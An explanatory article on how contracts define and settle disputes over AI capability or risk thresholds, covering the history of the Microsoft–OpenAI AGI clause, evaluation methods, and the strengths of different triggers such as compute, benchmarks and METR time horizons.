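# How contracts settle disputes over whether an AI model has crossed a capability or risk threshold

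## What a threshold clause does and why its trigger is disputed

A threshold clause is a contract term that changes the parties' rights or duties once an AI model reaches a stated level of capability or risk. It can appear in a contract between a developer of large AI models and a firm that licenses the models, invests in the developer or rents it computing power. When a model crosses the threshold, a licence may end, a payment may fall due, or one side may gain the right to suspend a service. Most of these contracts are confidential, so outsiders do not know how many contain a threshold clause.

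In a hypothetical case, a developer licenses its models to a software company, which builds them into a programming tool. The licence runs until the developer has a model that can do a week of a skilled engineer's work unaided. The developer announces that its newest model can do this and that the licence is over. The software company disagrees because the model failed one job in four during a two-week trial. Both sides have test results. If the developer is right, the software company must buy the new model at whatever price the developer asks, or do without it.

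The best-known threshold clause linked some of Microsoft's rights in OpenAI's technology to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the point at which machines match people at intellectual work. The two companies dropped the clause in April 2026. Its unclear terms and the sums at stake made a contractual dispute almost inevitable, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*.

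### The four parts of the clause

In the invented licence, the clause might read like this:

> The licensee receives each new model until one can complete, without human help, at least 80% of software jobs that take a skilled engineer one week. When the developer gives notice that a model has reached this level, an independent expert decides within 60 days whether it has. If the expert agrees, the licensee keeps the models it already uses but receives neither the new model nor any later one. Either party has 30 days to ask a court to set the decision aside, but only for fraud or an obvious error.

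The *trigger* is the fact someone must establish, here that a model can complete 80% of such jobs alone. The *determination* is the decision on whether that fact is true. The *consequence* is the resulting change in rights, here the loss of new models. *Review* is any chance the losing side has to reopen the decision, which this clause limits to one month and two narrow grounds.

The trigger and the determination are easy to confuse, and the invented clause does not cover the time between them. The model may have reached 80% in March although the expert does not rule until May, and the clause does not settle whether the licensee may use the new model in between. Two months matter a great deal in this business. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the last quarter's revenue, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces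 commoditization risks*, a report on the prospectus the company filed in October 2026.

The parties can let one of themselves decide whether the threshold has been crossed, which is quick but gives the decision to someone with a stake in the answer. They can also leave it to a court, an arbitrator or an expert. A court usually sits in public and hears specialists from both sides. An arbitrator hears both sides in private and makes an award that courts enforce under statute. An expert is a specialist who answers one defined question under the contract. The law firm HSF Kramer considers expert determination well suited to technical questions but poorly suited to disputes that need extensive disclosure of documents. Ashurst's *Expert Determination* (2024), another law firm's guide, gives 90 days as a typical limit for the decision. All of this is ordinary commercial practice, but no public ruling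 by a court, arbitrator or expert on an AI model's contractual threshold has come to light.

A threshold borrowed from a developer's published safety policy would supply only part of the clause. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published capability thresholds at which they strengthen their own security and safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that these policies cover what a developer must do as capability rises but barely cover who downstream may obtain the model. The contract would still have to set out the licensee's rights and how the licensee can challenge a finding.

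### Who gains when a model crosses the line

In the licence case, the developer wants a finding that the threshold has been crossed, because the licence then ends and the developer can charge a new price for the new model or keep it for its own products. The licensee wants to delay that finding.

The same developer might also have a contract with the cloud provider whose data centres run its models. This contract lets the provider suspend any model that would give an untrained person serious help in breaking into a hospital's computer network. Outside researchers report that the newest model would do so, and the provider, worried about its liability and reputation, wants to suspend it. The developer has just spent a month telling its licensee how well the model writes software. It now argues that the model would give an intruder little help and that its filters block such requests anyway.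 Breaking into a network is largely programming, so the evidence that wins the first dispute may hurt the developer in this one.

Anthropic paused training of its next flagship model for more than a month over security concerns, and its prospectus warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Anthropic chose to pause, but a developer has a stronger reason to contest a finding that its model crossed a threshold if the contract lets a counterparty impose the pause.

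An investor's interest depends on what it has promised and what it already owns. Mint's *Explained* reports that Amazon has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion, in instalments of $5 billion, as Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the published contracts. Accountants and engineers can check milestones like these by auditing revenue or counting chips. If the milestone were a capability, the developer would want to declare it reached, and an investor that no longer wanted the deal would want to deny it. Amazon's contract with OpenAI may contain such a milestone. GeekWire, a technology news site, reports that an undisclosed event could oblige Amazon to invest another $35 billion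 on five business days' notice. Some journalists have guessed that the event is AGI, but the public part of the filing does not show whether they are right.

Shareholders have a different worry, which is that a finding of danger will stop sales and lower the value of their stake. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would remain in place if the company missed a revenue target.

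Cloud providers are the parties whose leanings are hardest to predict. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* quotes Anthropic's prospectus, which describes them as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", and 48% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through them. A provider that suspends a model loses fees and damages its own investment, but it also takes a rival to its in-house models off the market. A contract that lets a cloud provider decide whether a threshold has been crossed has to account for all of these interests.

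### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The licence in the example sets a threshold for what a model can do (a capability threshold), while the hosting contract sets one for the harm the model could cause or make easier (a risk threshold). In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) define risk thresholds by the likelihood and severity of harm. They take examples from older industries such as American aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An estimate of the risk from a model depends partly on what the model can do, and also on how many people want to misuse it, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared.

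Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, put this into a formula. For one kind of attack, the expected harm in a year is

N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the damage from each success. The harm that a model adds is the result with the model minus the result without it. They then scale that harm by a factor for the form of release. The factor is 1 when the public can use the model over the internet through the developer's servers. It falls below 1 when only vetted customers can, and it may exceed 1 when the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the model, because anyone can then copy the model and strip out its safeguards.

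Invented figures show how much the form of release matters. Without the model, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year on hospital networks, 2% succeed and each success costs $1 million, for a total of $20 million. With the model publicly available online, they make 1,500 attempts and 4% succeed, which raises the total to $60 million, so the model adds $40 million of harm. If that added harm is multiplied by 0.25 when only vetted customers have access and by 2 when the weights are published, it becomes $10 million or $80 million. The model would then cross a $50 million contract threshold only if the developer published the weights, even though its capabilities are the same in every case.

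Few real figures of this kind exist. Anterola and colleagues call their values illustrative, and for biological weapons they found the evidence too weak to support any number. Estimates of how well safeguards work have the same weakness. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which sets out how a developer might argue that its protections suffice, describes its model of added harm as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. It also warns that very cautious assumptions risk "crying wolf"; in a hosting contract, each false alarm would suspend the service.

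The wording of a threshold does not always show whether it is based on capability or risk. Koessler and colleagues note that OpenAI's 2023 safety policy called its thresholds "risk thresholds" but defined them by what models could do. The wording can also determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Anterola and colleagues compared OpenAI's "High" level for cyberattacks, in its April 2025 policy, with Google DeepMind's threshold of September 2025. OpenAI's level depends on whether a model can, for instance, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model gives enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale. The same model can meet OpenAI's test without meeting Google DeepMind's.

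*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) identifies two more gaps in company thresholds. These thresholds often don't specify whether the imagined attacker is a novice or an expert, and many compare a new model with earlier AI models instead of with people who have no AI. If each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, a contract clause that compares it with its predecessor may never take effect, no matter how dangerous the models eventually become.

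Koessler and colleagues advise companies to use risk estimates to help choose a capability threshold and then to rely mainly on that threshold, because capability is easier to measure than risk. The parties to the hosting contract could do the same and suspend any model that completes a given set of simulated break-ins. They would have less to argue about, but they would also suspend some models whose safeguards work well, and the developer would presumably want a better price in return.

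### What an evaluation is

An evaluation tests a model by giving it a set of tasks and scoring the results, for example by the share of tasks completed. The tasks are almost always stand-ins for the capability or risk of concern. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes dangerous-capability evaluations as measurements on "proxy tasks" that should give strong evidence of where a model stands in relation to a threshold. It also explains that these evaluations seldom settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, because thresholds can be abstract and a phrase such as "meaningfully increases" needs a precise meaning before anyone can test it.

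In the licence dispute, both sides used the same 200 week-long software jobs, but the developer measured a score of 83% and the licensee 75%. This could happen without either side cheating. They may have tested different *checkpoints*, which are versions of the model saved on different days. They may also have used different *harnesses*, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions, with the developer's letting the model run its code and correct its mistakes and the licensee's allowing only one attempt. The developer also spent weeks on *elicitation*, which means trying to get a model to show its full ability, here by testing prompts and giving it more computing time.

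According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a risk threshold should be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to agree on the result. The same standard is sensible for a capability threshold, but the invented clause fails it because the word "can" doesn't specify the resources. The developer reads it as what the model can do for the most skilled users, while the licensee reads it as what the model does for a customer. An outsider may be unable to check either reading because, as Anterola and colleagues observe, companies often rely on private internal tests.

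*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating test results as lower bounds on what a model can do, because weak elicitation produces low scores. A model may fail a task it can do if the testers don't find the right way to draw out the ability, so a failure is weaker evidence than a genuine success. This favours whoever claims that a model has crossed a capability threshold. In the hosting dispute it works against the developer, which would have to show that nobody can get the dangerous help out of the model. The paper also asks companies to report tests from both before and after they add safeguards. The earlier test is the natural evidence for a capability threshold, while a risk threshold requires the later one as well.

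A developer's internal alarm is weaker evidence of a crossed threshold than it may seem. Evaluations take time and cannot run constantly, so developers build in a safety buffer, as the Google DeepMind paper describes, by setting the alarm at a test result that means the model is getting close to the threshold. A licensee could fairly reply that the alarm is meant to go off early.

Any score depends partly on chance, because the 200 jobs are a sample of all the week-long jobs that the clause covers, and another 200 would have given a somewhat different result. A *confidence interval* is a range around the score that allows for this variation. Testers usually calculate it so that, if they repeated the test many times, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate. The range is about 78% to 88% for the developer's score of 83%, and about 69% to 81% for the licensee's score of 75%. Both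 ranges include the contract's 80% threshold.

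## The Microsoft–OpenAI AGI clause, 2019 to 2026

The AGI clause dates from July 2019, when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI. The companies rewrote it at least twice before dropping it in April 2026. OpenAI never publicly declared AGI under any version, so no board, court or panel had to apply the clause to a real model. Much of what outsiders know about its history comes from hundreds of internal documents made public in a lawsuit against both companies by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI.

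### 2019: OpenAI's board decides

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it added a company that could raise money from investors but capped their profits. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's case, reports that Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, with an option for a second billion. In return, Microsoft got a commercial licence and the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing. OpenAI's announcement of the deal described what it was licensing as "pre-AGI technologies" (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

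The contract stayed confidential until May 2026, when it became an exhibit at the trial of Musk's case. According to The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the 36-page contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's charter, a public statement of its mission from 2018, uses the same definition but with the plural "highly autonomous systems". The difference might have mattered in a dispute, because a company with one model that outperforms accountants, another that outperforms lawyers, and so on across the economy could claim to have met the charter's definition, whereas the contract seems to require a single system that outperforms humans at most of the work.

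Neither version specifies how to measure "most". Suppose a model outperforms people in 60% of occupations, but those occupations pay only 40% of all wages. The model meets the definition if "most" refers to the number of occupations, but not if it refers to the value of the work. The parties could also have disagreed about whether physical work counts and whether the model has to beat the average worker or the best one.

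OpenAI's board had the power to decide whether the company had reached AGI. If it declared AGI, Microsoft would lose access to future models, according to GeekWire. The Verge's account of the exhibit quotes the definition but no term on how Microsoft could challenge the board. Microsoft could approve or reject what an OpenAI memo of June 2019 called "Major Decisions". GeekWire's examples from the memo include changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, and any merger or dissolution, but not a declaration of AGI. Unless the contract had some other procedure, Microsoft would have had to sue and argue about the definition in court.

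Microsoft's emails suggest why it was willing to accept such a term. Harry Shum, who led its AI research, wrote in early 2018 that he had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no "immediate breakthrough in AGI". Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, expected the main return to come from OpenAI's use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Letting the licence end at AGI probably seemed a small concession to people who thought AGI was far off and planned to earn their return from Azure.

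The board was also poorly placed to decide whether a model was AGI. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned of it from screenshots on Twitter. Toner testified that she was "used to the board not being very informed". Directors with so little information would have depended on OpenAI's managers for any evidence.

Microsoft could also influence who sat on OpenAI's board. In November 2023 the board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Microsoft learned of it only 10 to 15 minutes before he did. Within days Microsoft's executives were texting Altman their opinions of possible new directors, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, answered one name with "Strong strong no". GeekWire notes that Musk's lawyers chose these documents to support his claims, so the record is partial, but it shows Microsoft helping to screen candidates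 for a board that could end its access to new models.

### 2023: "sufficient AGI" and the profit test

In January 2023, Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI. An agreement from that year added a second threshold, "sufficient AGI", based on profit. The Information, a technology news site, described the test in December 2024, citing documents OpenAI had given investors. In the passage Willison quotes, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI's systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion in total. According to WIRED, OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement that it had reached this threshold, which Microsoft could not unreasonably withhold.

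The $100 billion figure came from the cap on investors' profits, not from any measure of intelligence. Hood said in 2019 that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 targeted a $92 billion return, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). A threshold near $100 billion would therefore have protected Microsoft's access until OpenAI could afford to pay its early backers in full.

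The reported profit test would have required a forecast, because it depended on a system's *ability* to generate $100 billion in profits. It may therefore have been no easier to settle than a comparison with human workers, even though accountants can audit profits. Suppose a new system earns $5 billion in profit in its first year. At that rate it takes 20 years to reach the total, but if profits grow by half each year, it takes less than six. The reported wording has no deadline, so OpenAI could have argued that the system already had the ability while Microsoft was still waiting for the money to come in. At a hearing, their experts would have argued about prices and competitors, which have little to do with the system's cognitive abilities.

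It is still unclear how the two thresholds fitted together. In WIRED's June 2025 account, a declaration by OpenAI's board was enough to cut Microsoft off from the new technology, and the profit test was separate. In its July 2025 account, both conditions had to be met. GeekWire's description of the old terms, in which the board's declaration ends Microsoft's access to future models, agrees with the June account. The Information's wording, that AGI would be achieved "only when" the systems could make the profits, fits the July account better. The companies have not published the 2023 agreement, which would settle the question.

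On the June reading, OpenAI could act first, and Microsoft would have had to go to court while OpenAI withheld its newest models. On the July reading, OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement and would have had to sue if Microsoft refused. In that suit, the judge would normally ask whether Microsoft had reasonable grounds for refusing, which would have been much easier for Microsoft to show than that a model was not AGI.

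### Musk's attempt to prove AGI in court

In a complaint filed in San Francisco on 29 February 2024, Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its mission (Musk 2024, *Complaint*). He claimed that OpenAI had "reached the threshold of AGI" and had then locked the technology down for private gain (reproduced in HackerNoon, *OpenAI sued by Elon Musk for violating non profit charter*). His example was GPT-4, released in March 2023. As evidence, he cited a statement by Microsoft's own scientists that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

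If Musk was right that GPT-4 was AGI, a licence limited to pre-AGI technology would, on its face, not have covered it. But he was not a party to the licence, and the exclusion may have applied only once the board declared that AGI had been reached. In that case, Microsoft's rights would not have changed even if he was right. The enthusiastic research paper he used as evidence in his lawsuit was also weaker support than it looked, because the scientists had called the system incomplete.

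When Musk's claims reached a federal jury in Oakland in spring 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jurors that "this isn't a technical case". The Information reported that she stopped both sides from detailing the risks of AGI because the issue was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. Musk lost in May because he had sued too late, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). No court has ruled on whether any OpenAI model meets the contract's definition of AGI.

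### 2025: the clause as a bargaining tool

According to press reports, OpenAI executives had discussed by mid-2025 declaring AGI because of a coding agent, a program that writes and tests software with little supervision. Programming is only one kind of work, so OpenAI would have struggled to defend this declaration under the 2019 definition. It might have replied that a system able to write any software can do most other office work through the programs it writes. Even a weak declaration could have been useful as a threat, because Microsoft would have faced a long lawsuit while its access to new models was in doubt.

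A related argument concerned "Five Levels," an unpublished OpenAI research paper that set out a scale for grading how general an AI system's abilities are. People familiar with the paper told WIRED that its specific claims could have made it harder to declare AGI, and that the Microsoft contract was one reason OpenAI held it back. OpenAI denied withholding the paper to protect the partnership. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but the concern was realistic. If the scale had placed OpenAI's best model well short of the top, Microsoft could have shown the paper to a judge, much as Musk did with the words of Microsoft's scientists.

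Microsoft also had leverage, because OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to convert its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, confirmed in testimony quoted by GeekWire that the conversion was a "Major Decision" requiring that approval. A large investment led by SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, depended on OpenAI completing the conversion by the end of 2025. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but it could delay the investment by withholding approval. The companies signed an outline agreement on 11 September 2025 and closed the deal, which included a new AGI clause, on 28 October.

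### October 2025: an expert panel with less to decide

Under the new clause, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. According to the companies' joint announcement (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's research until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's exclusive licence and Azure's exclusive right to host OpenAI's API (the service through which other companies' software uses the models) would last "until" AGI. The announcement did not mention verification for these exclusive rights, so it is unclear whether they would have ended with the declaration or with the panel's finding.

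The most valuable right no longer depended on the panel's decision. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including those built after AGI, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails" that the announcement did not define. A finding of AGI would have denied Microsoft every future model under the 2019 terms, but by late 2025 Microsoft would still have had those models, though other companies might have had them too.

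The research rights covered the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its systems, as well as models it intends only for research or internal use. They did not cover ordinary model weights or the code for running and adapting the models, which Microsoft would keep. The internal models might have caused the most trouble, since a developer could well keep its first AGI system in-house for months. Once the panel had verified AGI, OpenAI would have had a reason to label a model internal, while Microsoft would have had a reason to call it an unreleased product.

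OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, and GeekWire puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at more than $20 billion. If the 20% applied to all of that, the panel's finding would still have saved OpenAI about $4 billion a year at 2025 sales. Microsoft would have lost that income, but it owned roughly 27% of OpenAI after the deal, so about $1.1 billion of the $4 billion would have belonged to it indirectly.

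OpenAI had the larger financial interest in a finding of AGI, so it made sense to have someone else check the claim. But the announcement didn't specify who would sit on the panel, what test its members would apply, how long they could take or whether the losing side could appeal. It also didn't specify whether "verify" meant testing the model afresh or only judging whether OpenAI's claim was reasonable. It is also unclear whether OpenAI could have tried again with its next model after a rejection. The companies may have settled these matters in the confidential contract, but they never published a procedure or named a panel member.

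The same deal contained two other technical thresholds. Microsoft could now pursue AGI independently, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. The companies set these limits well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time. Computing power can be measured, so a breach of the limits would be much easier to prove than the achievement of AGI. OpenAI also gained the right to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they met "requisite capability criteria". The announcement gave no figures for either threshold.

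### 2026: dates replace the trigger

Four months later the clause was still in place. On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft's largest rival in cloud computing. In a joint statement the same day (OpenAI, 2026), Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed that the definition of AGI "remains the same", as does the process for determining whether it has been achieved. Azure also remained the only cloud for OpenAI's stateless API, which keeps no memory between requests, even for requests that came out of the work with Amazon.

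On 27 April the companies replaced the arrangement. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress" and up to a fixed total, as Microsoft (2026) announced. Willison took the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause was dead, and Directions on Microsoft (2026), an advisory firm that follows the company, read it the same way. These are the main rights as the two announcements describe them:

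| Right | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Hosting of OpenAI's API | Only on Azure until AGI | Any cloud provider |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's rights to research | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |

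Disagreements about a model's capability no longer affect the payments or the licence to models and products. If OpenAI claims in 2028 to have reached AGI, it still owes Microsoft a share of its revenue, and Microsoft can still use the model. The parties can have an ordinary accounting dispute over how much revenue OpenAI earned.

### Why the companies dropped it

The new terms are simpler and more predictable, which is the official reason for adopting them. But they would have had the same advantages in February, when Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed the AGI process, so the wish for predictability doesn't explain why the companies acted in April.

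OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud probably led to the renegotiation. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report by The Information that the plan set off the talks because Microsoft feared it would break the Azure contract. Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, reportedly handled the talks themselves. Microsoft had hinted at disputing the Amazon deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft. The day after the new terms came out, OpenAI announced that it would offer its models on Amazon's cloud, according to The Indian Express' *How Amazon may have pushed Microsoft into backing OpenAI years before ChatGPT*.

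This account convincingly explains why the companies reopened the contract and why Microsoft's exclusive rights ended. It explains less convincingly why they dropped the AGI panel, since they could have let OpenAI sell through Amazon and still had the panel decide when the payments ended. However, once the exclusive rights were gone, only the payments and the research rights still depended on AGI, and there was little reason to keep an untested panel for those.

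OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public better explains the new payment terms. According to Mint's *OpenAI and Microsoft cap revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion*, The Information put the cap at $38 billion and suggested that it could help OpenAI's pitch to investors, but Reuters could not verify the figure. At a 20% share, OpenAI would reach that cap after $190 billion of revenue.

Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI owes Microsoft $8 billion a year from 2026 on, ignoring the slower payment schedule that the companies agreed in October. Under the October terms, OpenAI would pay $16 billion if the panel verified AGI at the end of 2027, but $80 billion if it did so at the end of 2035. Under the April terms, OpenAI would pay for five years, for a total of $40 billion, or $38 billion with the reported cap. The April terms removed OpenAI's chance of stopping the payments early and Microsoft's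 chance of being paid for much longer. A buyer of the shares can therefore estimate the total without first predicting when AGI will arrive.

Another theory is that the companies realised nobody could settle whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Reuters thought a dispute was almost inevitable, and the companies had already moved the most valuable right outside the clause in October. But neither company has given this as its reason. *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* records that the trial of Musk's case also opened that week. A contract that depended on AGI would have been awkward for two defendants in a case about OpenAI's mission to build it, but the dates are the only evidence that the trial influenced them.

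On the available evidence, Amazon forced the renegotiation and the planned share sale shaped the new payment terms. The difficulty of deciding what counts as AGI probably made both companies more willing to drop the trigger, though this is an inference from their actions.

### Amazon's conditional investment

OpenAI may have agreed to a similar trigger with Amazon while the Microsoft clause was still in force. In February 2026, Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $35 billion of this subject to an undisclosed condition. According to press reports, OpenAI must either reach AGI or list its shares, but no public filing confirms this.

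If the reports are right, a finding of AGI would oblige Amazon to start paying OpenAI, whereas it would have let OpenAI stop paying Microsoft. OpenAI gains from the finding in both cases, so Amazon would need a definition of AGI and the same protection against a premature declaration that Microsoft obtained in October 2025. For two months, OpenAI could have had contracts with two rival cloud companies that both depended on AGI, possibly with different definitions of it.

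If OpenAI lists its shares first, which anyone can verify, Amazon pays its $35 billion and nobody has to decide whether a model is AGI. If OpenAI claims AGI first, the reported notice period of five business days would leave Amazon almost no time to test the model before the payment fell due, unless the contract requires someone to determine whether the model is AGI before the notice goes out.

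## Writing a trigger that can be decided

Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in 2019 on a definition of AGI that didn't specify how to measure it. A trigger is easier to decide if it specifies a measurement an outsider can repeat. The easiest measurements to repeat, such as revenue, often have little to do with the capability or risk the parties care about. Some are also easy for one party to influence.

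### Seven kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Cost of checking | Fit with capability or risk | Who can move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal definition | High, because experts argue over the words | Close on paper | Whoever makes the determination |
| Money | Low for past revenue, high for a forecast | Loose, because prices and competitors matter too | The party that sets prices and keeps the accounts |
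| Training compute | Low with good records | Loose | The developer |
| Benchmark score | Low to moderate | Good for the tasks in the test, uncertain beyond them | The developer and the benchmark's owner |
| Outside index | Very low | Good for general ability, poor for any one skill | The index's publisher |
| Level in a developer's safety framework | Low if the developer declares it, otherwise high | Often good for risk | The developer |
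| Public authority's finding | Low once the finding exists | Depends on what the law asks the authority to decide | The authority, and a party that can withhold an application |

A verbal definition is attractive at signature because it can describe exactly what the parties hope for or fear, but someone later has to turn the words into a test. The law firm Wiggin (2025) notes that AI tools may return different results from identical inputs, and advises parties to use threshold-based metrics instead of one-off pass/fail tests. In the software licence, that means using a success rate over many attempts, because a single impressive demonstration would prove very little.

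Revenue depends on more than the model. When the press reported the $100 billion test in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, OpenAI was losing money and expected no annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*. A highly capable model sold at a loss would never meet a profit test. The reported test also combined the profit condition with a verbal definition. Joining two conditions with "and" lets the party that wants delay contest either one, while "or" helps the party that wants the trigger met.

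Training compute is the number of calculations a developer performs to train a model. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 40% of that capacity goes into useful work. The total is about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the useful share is 30%, the total falls to about 4.7 × 10²⁵. Deciding whether the model crossed a trigger of 5 × 10²⁵ would therefore depend on the developer's logs. The larger weakness is that a developer can reach the same ability with less training compute, by using better methods or by letting a smaller model work longer on each answer. Compute is more useful as an early signal. The contract could require a full test of any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, and leave the parties' rights unchanged until the results come in.

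An outside index saves the parties the cost of testing. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99. A developer would find it hard to raise that number by preparing for one test. But the index has no natural unit. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note this drawback in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* when they compare the index with measures based on human working time. Nobody can translate 155 points into weeks of engineering or break-ins at hospitals, so the parties would have trouble choosing the right threshold.

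A contract can avoid both problems by using a level in the developer's own safety framework as the trigger, because the developer has already described the danger and chosen tests for it. But the developer usually also decides whether a model fits that description. In the hosting contract, a finding of danger suspends the service, so the cloud provider would be relying on the developer to report against its own interest.

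Neither party can easily fake a public authority's finding, and a party may need only a copy of a letter to prove it. However, the authority answers the question its statute sets, on its own timetable, and may never examine the model. A contract that uses such a finding therefore needs another way to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold in case the authority does nothing.

For most capability thresholds, a benchmark score is probably the best of the seven, provided that its tasks resemble the work in question. Test tasks tend to be tidier than real work. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, describes its software tasks as much "cleaner" than real paid labour and reports that AI agents did worse on messier ones. A licensee could narrow this gap by supplying jobs from its own records as test tasks.

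### Measures that change after signature

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, mostly unpublished. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), it addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338.

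The corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post by the marketing firm Digital Applied, puts Claude Fable 5 at 88% on the hardest tier, about ten points above its score on the old version. If that is right, the corrections would have caused the model to meet a contract trigger of 80% without any change in the model itself.

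If a developer had given notice on 20 May, during the month between the warning and the correction, the expert would have had to use a test that its publisher no longer trusted or wait for a new one with no fixed date. A contract should say whether the expert uses the existing test or waits in that situation.

A trigger based on rank, such as "the best score of any model on sale", would have been less affected by the FrontierMath corrections. But a model can lose first place to a competitor without becoming less capable, so rank suits a contract about commercial advantage better than one about ability or danger.

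Developers also abandon benchmarks, as OpenAI did in February 2026 with SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems. A contract could still require such a test, since the problems still exist, but the parties would have to run it themselves and would likely argue about whether its scores still meant anything.

Safety frameworks raise a more serious problem because one of the parties can rewrite them. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, reached version 3.0 in the same month. Suppose a hosting contract lets the cloud provider suspend any model that reaches a certain level "under the developer's safety policy". If the phrase covers later versions, the developer can make the level harder to reach, or delete it, by publishing a new version. If it covers only the version in force at signature, the developer might stop running the tests that version required.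 The contract should therefore copy the relevant text into a schedule and require the developer to keep testing against it.

### One model and a 300-minute trigger

METR is best known for its *time horizons*, which measure a model's ability by how long tasks take people. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The figure measures the difficulty of the tasks, and the model usually finishes them much faster.

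To calculate it, METR first records or estimates how long people need for each task. The model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))),

where p is the predicted chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, because when t equals h the exponent is zero and p is one half.

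Suppose the software licence ends when a model's 50% time horizon reaches 300 minutes, and the model is Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The first two figures below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks.

| Version of the measure | Time horizon | Is the trigger met? |
|---|---|---|
| Original 170 tasks | 289 minutes | No |
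| New set of 228 tasks, January 2026 | 320 minutes | Yes |
| After the March correction, with the full 20% cut | 256 minutes | No |

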